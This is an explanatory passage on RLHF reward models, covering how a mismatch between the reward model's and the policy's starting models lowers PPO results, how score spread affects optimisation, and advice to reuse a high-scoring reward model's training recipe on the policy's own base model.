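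The reward model's starting model mattered more than its benchmark score. When it differed from the policy's starting model, the policy's results dropped sharply, even for some of the highest-scoring reward models. For example, reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct worked poorly for a policy that started from Tülu 3 8B SFT. Both are versions of the same Llama base model, so a difference in later training was enough to cause the drop. Results also fell, though less, when the reward model's training prompts differed from those used in PPO, as when it was trained only on Skywork's data. The drop persisted under a looser penalty, and other reward model benchmarks also failed to predict it.

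The experiments do not establish why lineage matters. The reward model may judge unfamiliar responses less accurately, in which case a test on the policy's own responses should detect the problem. But the cause may also be something that accuracy does not measure. Malik and colleagues cite work by Razin and colleagues, who found that the spread of a reward model's scores also affects RLHF. Suppose two reward models rank four responses in the same order, one with scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 and the other with 1, 2, 3 and 4. Their accuracy is identical, but with the same penalty on the policy, the second pushes the policy ten times as hard toward the higher-scored responses.

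Malik and colleagues advise developers to copy the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of using the model itself. Developers would apply the recipe to the policy's own starting model, with prompts like those planned for RLHF. This produces a new reward model with a different base model, so developers have to remeasure accuracy on held-out users and response models.
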